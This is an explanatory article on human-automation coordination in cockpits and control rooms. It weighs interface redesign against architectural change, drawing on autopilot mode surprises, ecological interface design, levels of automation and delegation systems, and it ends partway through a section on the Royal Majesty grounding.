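# Human-Automation Coordination: Is Better Interface Design Enough, or Must the System Architecture Change?

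## Delegated authority, and what counts as interface or architecture

Human-automation coordination is the way people and automatic machines share control of an activity, such as flying an airliner or running a nuclear power plant. Engineers and psychologists have studied it mainly in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, where a machine acts for long stretches without new instructions and a person stands by to correct it. The arrangement usually works. When it fails, the person has often noticed too late that the machine was doing the wrong thing, or noticed in time but could not redirect it. For decades, some researchers have wanted to fix this by improving the displays and controls, while others have wanted to change the machine itself or the way control passes between machine and person.

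### An autopilot that changes mode by itself

A routine climb illustrates most of the problem with delegated authority. The pilot enters a target altitude, sets a rate of climb with a thumbwheel, and selects a setting called Vertical Speed, which makes the autopilot climb at that rate. The computer scientist John Rushby explains that as the aircraft nears the target, another setting, called Capture, automatically becomes active and eases the aircraft into level flight. The pilot never selects Capture, and no one touches the controls when it becomes active.

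Vertical Speed and Capture are *modes*, settings that determine how the machine responds to a given input. AeroSafety World (2008), an aviation safety magazine, quotes Boeing researchers who count about 25 modes on a typical transport aircraft, including those for thrust, lateral and vertical control. The researchers found that some pilots wrongly believed that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the flight plan in the aircraft's computer.

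*Authority* covers what a machine may do without further approval and whose action prevails in a conflict. The autopilot in Rushby's case has the authority to change its own mode. *Autonomy* is how far a machine can carry out an activity without human input. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. An autopilot that could land the aircraft unaided, but may not begin until the crew approves, has a great deal of autonomy but modest authority. A crude device that can push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up has a great deal of authority, even though its autonomy is modest.

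The *supervisor* is the person or people whose job is to monitor the machine and intervene when it goes wrong. On an airliner, the two pilots are the supervisors. The Flight Safety Foundation (2000) advises them to monitor the automatic flight system at all times, comparing the displayed modes with the resulting speed, heading and altitude. The pilot at the controls always keeps the authority to choose a more direct level of automation, select another mode or fly by hand.

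An *automation surprise* occurs when a machine does something its supervisor did not expect. David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied these events among airline crews with NASA funding. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), they describe a problem that starts well before the surprise, with a mismatch between what the crew believes the autopilot will do and what it will actually do. An uncommanded mode change of the Capture kind, which they call an indirect mode change, can cause this mismatch. Crews generally discovered it from the aircraft's behavior rather than the displays, when the aircraft flew past the point where its descent should have begun or went through its target altitude, and by then they might have little time to recover. *Using Model Checking to Detect Automation Surprises* takes its main example from a NASA study in which twenty-two airline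 crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators, and observers recorded five scenarios in which an aircraft strayed from its altitude.

Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when a machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's understanding of it has gaps, and feedback about its present and future behavior is weak. Only the weak feedback is squarely a display problem. Acting without a fresh instruction is a property of the machine, and gaps in understanding owe as much to training as to design. Mauro makes a similar distinction in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, concluding that surprises caused by a mistaken understanding of how the machine works need a different remedy from those caused by missing information about its current state.

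A supervisor also needs observability and directability. *Observability* is how easily people can see what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Woods and Sarter distinguish it from the mere presence of data. Small text on the pilot's main display names the current modes and shows the switch to Capture, but a pilot who is busy elsewhere can miss it. One pilot told them that changes "can always sneak in unless you stare at it." They judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. *Directability* is how easily people can change what the machine does, short of switching it off. Without it, even a supervisor who sees exactly what is wrong can only take over by hand, perhaps while the situation is getting worse.

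### Wiener's literal-minded machine

Now suppose that the altimeter feeding the autopilot reads a thousand feet too high. Capture becomes active when the autopilot computes that it should, and the aircraft levels off smoothly a thousand feet too low. The autopilot has worked as its designers intended, but it acted on a false altitude reading.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned about this sort of machine in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). In the revised text, he writes that a decision-making machine that cannot learn "will be completely literal-minded." He illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum as consolation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener advised against letting such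 a machine decide our conduct unless we have first examined the laws of its action and know that we can accept the principles behind it. He did not think learning would solve the problem, because a machine that learns, which he compared to the genie in the bottle, need not decide as we would.

The idea has since shifted somewhat. The father in the story gets exactly what he asked for, and the fault lies in the request. Cognitive systems engineers now use *literal-minded machine* for one that cannot detect whether its model of the world fits the world it is in. With such a machine, the request may have been sensible. In both versions, the machine continues at full strength because it cannot detect the mismatch, so someone outside it has to.

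This mismatch differs from the one behind a mode surprise. In Rushby's climb, the autopilot has the correct altitude but the pilot may be mistaken about the autopilot, so a clearer mode display would help. With the bad altimeter, the pilot may understand the autopilot perfectly, but the autopilot is working from a false altitude. The same display would correctly show Capture while the aircraft flew to the wrong altitude.

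### The joint cognitive system

Cognitive systems engineering studies these problems. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded the field in the early 1980s and named it in a 1983 paper. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was still recent, and existing theories of safety could not explain how the operators had become so confused about what was happening inside the plant. A similarly named approach, cognitive engineering, applied cognitive science to improving the interaction between people and computers. Hollnagel and Woods wanted a larger unit of analysis, which they called the *joint cognitive system*. It consists of the people and machines that do a piece of cognitive work together, studied as one system.

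Mode errors show why it is useful to analyze the person and machine as a joint system. A pilot commits a mode error by doing what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Woods and Sarter point out that this requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes, so neither "human error" nor "machine failure" describes it. A team working for the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of US government and industry, identified mode confusion as a factor in several major accidents. Yet when Woods and Sarter presented designers with evidence of such breakdowns, the designers often replied that the system had "performed as designed" and that the crew had behaved erratically, both of which can be true when the joint system has failed.

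Treating the pilot and autopilot as one system does not show which remedy to choose, though, because a better display and a better autopilot would both change that system.

### A test for telling interface from architecture

Under a workable test, a change is *architectural* if it alters what the machine senses, computes or may do, or how control passes between agents, whether people or machines. It is an *interface change* if it alters only what people see or hear, or the form of the controls they use to command the machine. Any such line is partly a convention. Woods and Sarter quote a humorous dictionary that defines an interface as "an arbitrary line of demarcation" for dividing the blame when something malfunctions.

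A new mode label could distinguish a climb that will stop at the assigned altitude from one that will not. Adding it would be an interface change if the autopilot already has that information and flies exactly as before. US rules for airliners already require something similar. The autopilot regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the current mode to be indicated, including armed modes (those waiting to become active), transitions and reversions. The position of a selector switch does not count as that indication, and Rushby's case suggests why, since the switch stays where the pilot left it when the mode changes.

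Some displays are harder to classify as interface or architecture. Woods and Sarter ask for a warning when the automation is struggling or approaching the limit of its authority. They add that a simple alarm at a fixed threshold tends to come too early or too late, so the system must work out what counts as extreme in the current situation. That requires new computation, so under a strict reading of the test, the warning is partly architectural.

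A second sensor is architecture. An autopilot that compares two altimeters and stops acting when they disagree senses and computes something new, even if the pilot sees the same panel as before on every ordinary flight. (In the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software that pushed the nose down relied on a single sensor.)

A limit on authority is also part of the architecture, because a cap on how far the autopilot may move a control surface can change what the autopilot may do without changing any display. Woods and Sarter observe that automation can compensate silently for icing or engine trouble until it nears its limit, and the crew then takes over late and unprepared. A tighter limit with no signal to the crew would make them take over sooner, but the takeover would be no easier to handle.

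An override is partly interface and partly architecture. The interface is what the pilot touches, such as a button or the control column, and moving the button to where the hand naturally falls changes only the form of a control. The architecture determines how the machine responds. It might yield and stay off, yield for a few seconds and then resume, or keep pushing. The choice among these responses is a question of authority because it determines whose action prevails. For helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot and that each pilot have a means of disengaging it or any malfunctioning component. The airliner rule adds that the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. A manufacturer could not meet that requirement by redesigning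 a button. People who argue about whether a machine "has an override" may easily be talking about different things, because the term can refer to the button or to the machine's response.

Safety programs mix interface and architecture changes. *SE032*, an aviation safety recommendation on autoflight design, includes an announcement to the crew when the aircraft's response differs significantly from the autopilot's commands, which is largely an interface change. It also includes low-speed protection and logic that keeps the autopilot from disconnecting when it is properly correcting a deviation, which are both architecture changes. Few people would refuse a clearer display. The dispute is over whether clearer displays and controls would be enough if the machine and its authority stayed the same.

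### The 2024 exchange and the four positions

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published several of the rival views together in 2024. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) complained that researchers who test how people respond to failing automation had never clearly defined failure. A narrow definition, in which some function stops working, excludes accidents in which the automation did what its designers intended, while a very broad one includes so much that it explains little. They reviewed three aviation events that don't fit the narrow definition and proposed a taxonomy that separates elementary failures, such as the loss of a function, from systemic failures, such as automation working as intended in conditions its designers had not provided for, and from breakdowns in human-machine interaction, such as a hidden mode.

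Fifteen commentaries responded to the article or used it as a starting point, and they took different positions. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, held that the primary role of human factors specialists is to specify how the interface conveys the machine's state and behavior. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to place failures within a whole system of many people and many machine components. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) noted that the taxonomy sorts failures by the visible symptoms of design problems, and offered a complementary classification. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted how useful the concept of automation failure is once the boundaries of the system expand. Much of the discussion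 was about definitions and the design of experiments, and it did not settle what to build, but it showed that specialists in one small field could look at the same accidents and disagree about what had failed.

There are four main positions on the remedy. Advocates of better interfaces hold that a crew can manage very capable automation if the displays and controls make its state and behavior clear. Those who would change the division of work reply that a person who has handed over too much of a task is poorly placed to take it back, however good the display. Advocates of joint activity, meaning work in which people and machines depend on one another's actions and must coordinate them, want the machine to make its intentions visible and accept redirection partway through a task. Advocates of layered control assume that any machine with high authority will sooner or later be wrong about the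 world, and they want other parts of the system, human and automatic, to be able to catch the error and redirect the machine.

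## The view that better interfaces are the remedy

In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. The loss would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet, suffering severe damage, before they recovered it. Advocates of better interfaces object that nothing drew the crew's attention to how much correction the autopilot was applying. They find little to criticize in how it flew before it reached its limit, since its job was to keep the aircraft straight.

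### Norman's case against blaming "overautomation"

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) based a general argument on the 747 and two other flights. He wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting on high-risk work, and it was published in 1990. Many people then blamed such accidents on "overautomation", meaning that machines had taken over so much of the work that crews no longer knew the state of their aircraft. Norman agreed that crews had lost touch, but he blamed missing feedback rather than the amount of automation.

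His most detailed example comes from a report an airline captain filed with NASA's voluntary safety reporting system in 1987. The aircraft had just leveled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer, who managed the fuel, was feeding all three engines from the number 2 tank but saw the quantity in the number 3 tank falling. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot, after which the aircraft tended to roll. The second officer returned and reported fuel streaming from the wing. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been holding it level by slowly turning the wheel.

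The wheel had turned in full view of the crew, but neither pilot noticed until the fuel gauge made them suspicious. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a 727 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The second officer again missed the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. One informal session proves little, but it fits Woods and Sarter's distinction between data and observability.

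Norman then compares a captain who hands the flying to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. From the captain's point of view, both arrangements automate the task, and the captain gives up the same amount of work in each. But a first officer who had to hold the control wheel further and further to the right would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more," and the crew would start looking for a reason. If that remark saves the flight, the remedy is to design the autopilot to give similar feedback, and there is no need to give it less work.

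Norman also describes a case that involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, and investigators concluded that the captain had become incapacitated during the approach. The first officer had made nearly all the required callouts and received no reply. This did not alarm him, because the captain, who was president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever replied. Norman argues that a crew can also lose track of a flight when a human pilot gives no feedback.

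The Cape Cod crash supports the claim that automation is not to blame more strongly than the claim that feedback is the cure. The first officer could see the steep descent and the high airspeed but, as Norman acknowledges, was under social pressure not to interfere. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned incapacitation during an approach. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem, first officers were reluctant to take control, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. A clearer signal would have shortened only part of that delay.

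Norman argues that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. An engineer assigned to build a device that holds an aircraft level has finished once the device does so. The crew needs feedback only when something happens that the device cannot handle.

Norman's own remedy goes beyond a better panel. He described the automation of his day as having an intermediate level of intelligence, able to take over a task but unable to handle every abnormality or give sensible feedback on its own work. He would have accepted either less intelligence or more. He wrote that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusual wheel movement or an unexplained loss of fuel, but that nobody knew how to make one report the next anomaly, in some other system, without turning it into a nagging "back-seat driver". Norman therefore supports the interface camp's diagnosis more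 fully than its remedy. In a later essay on self-driving cars, he summarized the 1990 paper as arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors learn complacency.

### Seven things to convey, on one flight

Norman said that crews needed continual feedback but did not specify its content. Randall Mumaw, a psychologist who has worked at NASA Ames, specifies it for autopilots and related systems. His *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* argues that for automation to be an effective crewmember, the interface must address seven things: the automation's state, its targets, its limitations in achieving them, any approach to an operational boundary, the validity of the data, whether events are operationally reasonable, and how to intervene. Norman's example of the leaking airliner can illustrate all seven.

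On that flight, a display of *state* would have shown the autopilot engaged and holding altitude, and a display of *targets* would have shown 35,000 feet and the selected course. These correct readings would not have helped, because the aircraft was where it was supposed to be. Such displays matter more on a flight like Rushby's climb, where the mode changes without a command. Even common modes can be unclear on existing flight decks. AVweb's *Autopilot Automation* reports that Geiselman and his co-authors, a group that includes airline pilots and flight instructors, found that cockpit automation does not effectively communicate whether it is following a commanded heading or tracking a navigation course.

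The crew of the leaking aircraft needed to know the autopilot's *limitations*. It could counter the imbalance only as far as it could turn the wheel. A bar showing how much of that travel it had used would have grown longer as the fuel drained. This is close to the signal Norman wanted, which would show that the autopilot was compensating more than usual, or more than when the crew first engaged it. An *operational boundary* can be a different limit. On this aircraft, it might be the largest fuel difference between the wings that is safe. The crew would need to know they were approaching it even if the autopilot had plenty of wheel travel left.

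The second officer's problem was *data validity*, because either the number 3 tank was losing fuel or its gauge was wrong. The crew found out by looking out of the window, which works for a visible leak but not for most sensor faults. An interface could compare the fuel missing from the tanks with the fuel the engines had burned, and mark the gauge reading as confirmed or doubtful. The same kind of check would help with the false altimeter described earlier.

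A check of what is *operationally reasonable* covers the whole situation, because every instrument may read within its normal range while the combination makes no sense. For example, a tank that feeds no engine should not be emptying, and an aircraft in steady cruise should not need more and more right wheel. The second officer did the fuel check in his head. Finally, the crew needed to know *how to intervene*. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, he took over an aircraft that tended to roll. A display could have shown him beforehand how much wheel he would have to hold.

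Critics object that a machine must compute some of these things, such as the comparison between fuel burned and fuel missing, before it can show them.

An alternative to redesigning the displays is to teach pilots how the automation behaves. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation did something unexpected. Between 19% and 86% of the answers were complete and correct, depending on the event. Since all the respondents were airline pilots, this spread suggests that some automation behavior is much harder to understand than the rest, and training could concentrate on it.

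However, training cannot prepare anyone for behavior that nobody has documented. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) discusses an accident for which there was no appropriate training, no written guidance and no likelihood that operational experience would have protected the crew. In such an event, the pilots can learn what the machine is doing only as it happens. This supports the case for better displays, although Dekker also counts culture and legacy systems among the causes.

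### Ecological interface design

Mumaw's list covers what an autopilot display should include. The designer of a power plant's control room needs a way to work out the equivalent list, and the hardest part is allowing for faults no one has thought of. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set out a method for this in *Ecological Interface Design*. They call it ecological partly because it begins with the operator's working environment as well as the operator.

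The method came out of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory that originally focused on nuclear plant safety. Researchers there reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents. They found that the errors behind the accidents arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. Designers usually chose what to display by selecting a set of events and working out what an operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that this procedure cannot, by definition, cover events outside the set.

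Vicente and Rasmussen start instead with a plant that is working properly. Its variables are related in certain ways because of physical laws, the equipment and the purposes the plant was built for. They call these relations constraints. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator who can see every constraint that matters to the plant's goals can, in principle, see a fault that nobody predicted. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the display has to show all of these constraints and every variable in them.

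The designer first analyzes the *work domain*, describing the plant itself rather than the procedures its operators follow. A list of procedures would bring back the old problem, because each procedure assumes a situation that someone foresaw. The designer then arranges the description in an *abstraction hierarchy*, which covers the same system at several levels. Vicente and Rasmussen give five levels for industrial processes.

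For example, a small water tank might have to deliver 10 liters a minute to a factory while keeping 500 liters in reserve. An automatic controller measures the water level and opens or closes the inlet valve to hold it steady. The supply pipe can provide at most 15 liters a minute.

| Level | What it describes | The tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Deliver 10 liters a minute and keep 500 in reserve |
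| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Stored water changes by inflow minus outflow |
| Generalized function | The basic functions of the plant | Supplying, storing and delivering water |
| Physical function | Components and their connections | Inlet valve, tank, outlet pump and the pipes between them |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where each part is and what it looks like |

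The levels connect ends with means. An operator can move up from the inlet valve to see why it is there, or down from the plant's purpose to see how the plant achieves it. This helps the operator narrow the search for a fault quickly. In Vicente and Rasmussen's example of a broken television, a technician first identifies the function that has failed, such as the power supply, and then examines only the components that serve it.

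The last step is to turn the hierarchy into a display, and they give three principles for doing so. Operators should be able to act directly on the objects they see. Each constraint should have its own consistent visual cue. The display should also show the whole hierarchy, so that operators can reason from it when no familiar cue applies. These principles correspond to Rasmussen's distinction between behavior based on practiced skill, on learned rules and on reasoning from knowledge.

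They rely on visual cues because people judge quickly and fairly reliably by eye. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. Those who judged by eye were rarely exactly right but always close. More of those who used arithmetic got the exact answer, but the spread of their answers was more than ten times as wide. Vicente and Rasmussen conclude only that operators who use the same display for years are well placed to benefit from perception, not that perception is always better.

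Now suppose that the tank springs a leak. The water balance is:

change in stored water per minute = inflow − outflow − leak

The leak grows by 1 liter a minute every ten minutes. After twenty minutes, the tank is leaking 2 liters a minute, and the controller has raised the inflow to 12 liters a minute to compensate. The outflow is still 10, so the net change in stored water is 12 − 10 − 2 = 0. A display that shows only the level and the delivery rate gives no sign of a problem. The controller hides the leak much as the autopilot hid the loss of fuel.

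An ecological display could draw the inflow as a horizontal bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, on the same scale, with a line joining their ends. When the flows match, the line is vertical and the level should be steady. When the inflow is larger, the line leans and the level should be rising. With the leak, the line leans but the level does not move. The operator can see this mismatch, and the difference in length between the bars gives the size of the leak, 2 liters a minute.

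The controller can compensate until the leak reaches 5 liters a minute, because the supply stops at 15. That happens after fifty minutes, and the level then begins to fall. The balance display warns the operator much earlier, though not instantly, because real sensors are noisy. If each flow meter can be wrong by half a liter a minute, a gap of 1 liter a minute may be only meter error. In the worst case, this error hides the leak until it passes 2 liters a minute, at about twenty minutes, which still leaves the operator half an hour before the level starts to fall.

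A faulty inflow meter that reads 12 when the true flow is 10 could produce the same picture without a leak. If the display includes the inlet valve's position, which belongs to the physical level of the hierarchy, the operator can tell the two faults apart even if the designer never considered either one. A real leak makes the controller open the valve further than usual, but a faulty meter leaves the valve where it was, because the controller works from the water level and doesn't use the meter.

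Vicente and Rasmussen trace part of the confusion at Three Mile Island to a cue that lacked this kind of grounding. Operators judged how much water was in the reactor's cooling system from the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This worked in normal conditions, but once the coolant began to boil and steam formed, the level no longer indicated the amount of water. The operators kept using it anyway. A display of the coolant's pressure in relation to its boiling point would have let them see that the level was no longer a reliable guide.

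The method has limits, most of which its inventors state. Designers can show only the constraints they know about. Sensors cannot measure some important variables, although these can sometimes be calculated. Operators may also overlook or misinterpret the information they are shown. Vicente and Rasmussen had only preliminary experimental support in 1992, and they left open whether the method would work outside industrial processes. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed its later uses and found that designers had applied it to a wide variety of systems in many domains. This shows that other fields can use the method, but widespread use is not itself evidence that it improves performance.

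### An interpreter for existing autopilots

Researchers have proposed better autoflight displays since at least the time of Norman's paper. Edwin Hutchins developed one in *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, under the same NASA grant that had supported Norman. He defined mode management to include anticipating changes the system makes by itself, so a list of the current modes would not be enough.

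Mumaw (2021) writes in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that a handful of these redesigns removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors, yet the interfaces on the newest jets have changed little. He attributes this to money. Manufacturers want to keep common type ratings, which let pilots fly several versions of an aircraft on one qualification, and to limit training costs and the risk of certification problems.

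Mumaw's "Plan B" keeps the existing interface and adds a display that interprets it. The display uses simple graphics to answer two questions pilots ask about the autoflight system: what is it actually doing now, and what will it do next? On a climb like Rushby's, the display could show the aircraft's path rising and then leveling off at the target altitude. If the system were in a mode that would not level off there, the path would continue through the target altitude, and the pilot could see the problem before the aircraft climbed too high.

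Mumaw describes the evaluation of this display as initial. NASA funded it, and specialists at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory and NASA's Langley Research Center helped with the prototype and the testing. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, including Mumaw, tested a display concept with a similar aim, called "Automation Does What?", in a simulator at Langley (*Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*, 2020). They compared this display, and a second one that showed how the automation was configured, with a flight deck modeled on the Boeing 787. They collected flight data, questionnaires, eye-tracking records and expert observations, and held guided discussions with the pilots. The comparison with a 787 was demanding because a new display is worth adding to a modern flight deck only if it improves on it.

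Another Langley simulator study, *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State*, used ten airline crews to evaluate a system that calculates the aircraft's lateral and vertical path for the next five minutes from the automation's current and planned actions. Existing path indications assume constant conditions, so they can mislead a crew whose aircraft is slowing down, especially about whether it will meet an altitude restriction.

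Simulator studies can test whether a new display helps pilots predict the aircraft's behavior, but not whether airlines using it would have fewer accidents. To support that second claim, proponents of better interfaces have to argue from past accidents in which confusion about the automation was a factor.

### The practical case

Whatever the right theory of human attention, a supplementary display has the engineering advantage of leaving the autopilot's control software unchanged. A faulty display may mislead the crew, but it cannot move a control surface, so engineers and regulators have fewer hazards to examine. Airlines can fit the display to aircraft already in service, and researchers can isolate its effect by having crews fly the same scenarios on the same simulated aircraft with it on and off. A redesigned autopilot changes how the aircraft flies as well as what the crew sees, and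 years of experience with the old one may no longer apply.

Official recommendations have also favored better interfaces, though without much urgency. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which advised the US Federal Aviation Administration, analyzed safety and operational data and presented 29 findings and 18 recommendations in its 2013 report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. For the computers that manage the flight path, the group recommended better documentation, training and procedures in the near term and, in the longer term, research on new interfaces designed around pilots' tasks instead of the machine's logic.

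Mumaw's history of neglected redesigns counts against the claim that interface changes are cheap. They may cost less than a new autopilot, but manufacturers have still found them too expensive to adopt widely. His interpreter display avoids some of that expense by leaving the old panel in place, but pilots then keep the confusing mode labels and have another display to monitor.

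## The view that the division of work must change

A better display leaves the pilot with the same job, which is to watch a machine fly and step in when it goes wrong. Advocates of a different division of work think this job is the problem. For the airliner that leaked fuel in Norman's paper, they would want more than a bar showing how far the autopilot had turned the wheel. They might let the autopilot use a quarter of the wheel's travel on its own and require the crew's approval for more. The crew would then learn of the fuel imbalance even if nobody was looking at the panel, because they would have a decision to make. The autopilot would also interrupt them on rough but harmless flights, so the designer has to choose that limit carefully.

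### Fitts's list and the ten levels

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people did better than the machines of the time, such as noticing faint signals, improvising and using judgment, and what machines did better, such as responding fast, repeating a routine and computing. Designers could then give each task to whichever did it better, a procedure now called *function allocation*. People later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, from "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At". According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Fitts's three main remedies for the shortcomings of human operators were training, design and automation.

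A list of this kind assigns each task to a person or a machine, but the two can also share a task. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, described ten levels at which a person and a computer could share a decision. The best-known version of the scale follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
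| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

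For a supervisor, the biggest step is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5, the machine does nothing if a distracted person fails to answer, but at level 6 it goes ahead. From level 7 to level 9, the machine always acts without approval, and only the feedback gets worse. The scale therefore combines authority with observability, and a change in level does not show which of them has changed.

### Four stages, and a collision warning as an example

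*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. The *degree of automation* is how much of the whole task, across all four stages, the machine performs. The designer first chooses levels and considers how they would affect the person's workload, awareness and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be, and revises the levels if necessary.

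The collision avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, is a decision aid that shows why it helps to separate the stages. Suppose two aircraft are 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. They will meet in half a minute, so TCAS has to get one or both crews to maneuver before then.

| Stage | What happens | How far TCAS automates it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | TCAS queries the other aircraft's transponder for its range and altitude | Almost completely |
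| Analyzing information | TCAS works out that the aircraft are 30 seconds apart | Almost completely |
| Selecting a decision | TCAS recommends one maneuver, such as a climb | Level 4 |
| Carrying out the action | The pilot flies the climb | Level 1 |

On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the maneuver itself, which raises the level of automation at the last stage and leaves the other three unchanged. A single number for the whole device would hide which stage had changed. Even four numbers would not show how much force the device's advice has. Level 4 suggests that a pilot may take or leave the advice, but airline procedures, which are not part of the device, generally require the pilot to follow it at once unless that would be unsafe.

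### Changing the division during the work

On most aircraft the division of work stays the same until a pilot switches a mode on or off. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues call this static automation in their review for the US Army, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (2024). They point out that it cannot adjust when a routine flight becomes difficult, and describe two alternatives that can.

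Under *adaptive automation*, the machine changes the division of work. It estimates the pilot's workload from heart activity, brain activity or eye movements, or from the phase of flight and the pilot's performance, and takes over tasks when the load seems too high. When the load is low, it can hand tasks back to keep the pilot engaged. The best argument for adaptive automation is that it could help a pilot who cannot ask for help. If the machine detected that the pilot was incapacitated and took control, passengers would not have to wait for a reluctant first officer to do so, as they did in the Cape Cod crash.

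An adaptive system also has a weakness, because it reassigns tasks without a command from the pilot, much as Rushby's autopilot switched itself to Capture. When the system's estimate of the pilot's workload drops, it may hand the pilot a task without the pilot noticing. Adaptive automation therefore needs good displays at least as much as static automation does, and Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals of when and why control is passing.

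With *adaptable automation*, the person decides when to raise or lower the level of automation to suit the situation. Pilots then know about each change because they made it. But choosing a level gives them another task when they already have too many.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman tried to reduce the effort of making that choice. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, they argue that people should delegate to machines roughly as they do to subordinates, and that this requires a shared model of the work, broken down into tasks and subtasks. They compare this to a sports team, where a coach calls a play by name and the players, who know what it involves, decide the details within it.

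Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes Playbook, a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. The supervisor might choose the play "Airfield Denial". The software has a model of that play, so it fills in the phases of flying to the target, attacking and leaving. The supervisor must supply a target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point, and can then press "Finish Plan" to have an automated planner work out the rest. In extreme cases, five selections are enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. A supervisor with more time or less trust can open the play and specify the formation, route or altitude on takeoff.

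Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction that a delegation system should support. The supervisor can set a goal, such as destroying an airfield, or a plan, which the machine must follow whatever the outcome. The supervisor can also require particular actions or states along the way, or forbid them ("do not fly through this valley"). The fifth kind is a policy, a set of priorities for situations that nobody can specify in advance. Miller's group built a policy system for allocating battlefield communications. Each rule has a value, and the system compares the totals for different courses of action. If delivering a medical message promptly added 10 points and delaying a weather map subtracted 2, the system would delay the map.

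For the first four kinds, the machine also has to report when it cannot comply. The Playbook planner does this if, for example, the chosen targets are too far away for the fuel on board. This is an advantage over an autopilot that compensates silently until it reaches its limit. However, if the fuel gauge read too high, the planner would approve the same mission. Delegation by plays therefore does not solve the problem of literal-minded machines, which act on their information even when it is wrong.

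Most of what makes Playbook useful is architectural, although its menus and map make it look like an interface. The planner does calculations that a conventional control station leaves to the person, and the choice of play sets the limits of the machine's authority. Miller acknowledged that neither of his two systems was fully implemented, and monitoring a mission in flight was still work in progress.

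Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested delegation interfaces in three experiments with a simulated game of capture the flag, reported in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005). Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, manual control of each robot's route, or both. They concluded that the results were initial evidence for delegation interfaces. A game with simple robots is very different from a cockpit, but it does test the central claim that people can direct several machines without either steering each one or giving up control.

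### The objection that work is not made of interchangeable parts

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore reject the assumption that a designer can give a person's task to a machine and leave the rest of the work as it was, which Fitts's list, the ten levels and to some extent the plays all share. In their view, a good design cannot be based on calculating who does what. They propose a different question about people and machines: "How do we make them get along together?"

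In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket. Its satellite receiver had lost the antenna signal more than a day earlier and had since been estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. The autopilot steered by those estimates. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs the grounding from the crew's point of view. It argues that people introduce automation because it promises quantitative gains, such as less workload and fewer errors, but that its consequences are qualitative.

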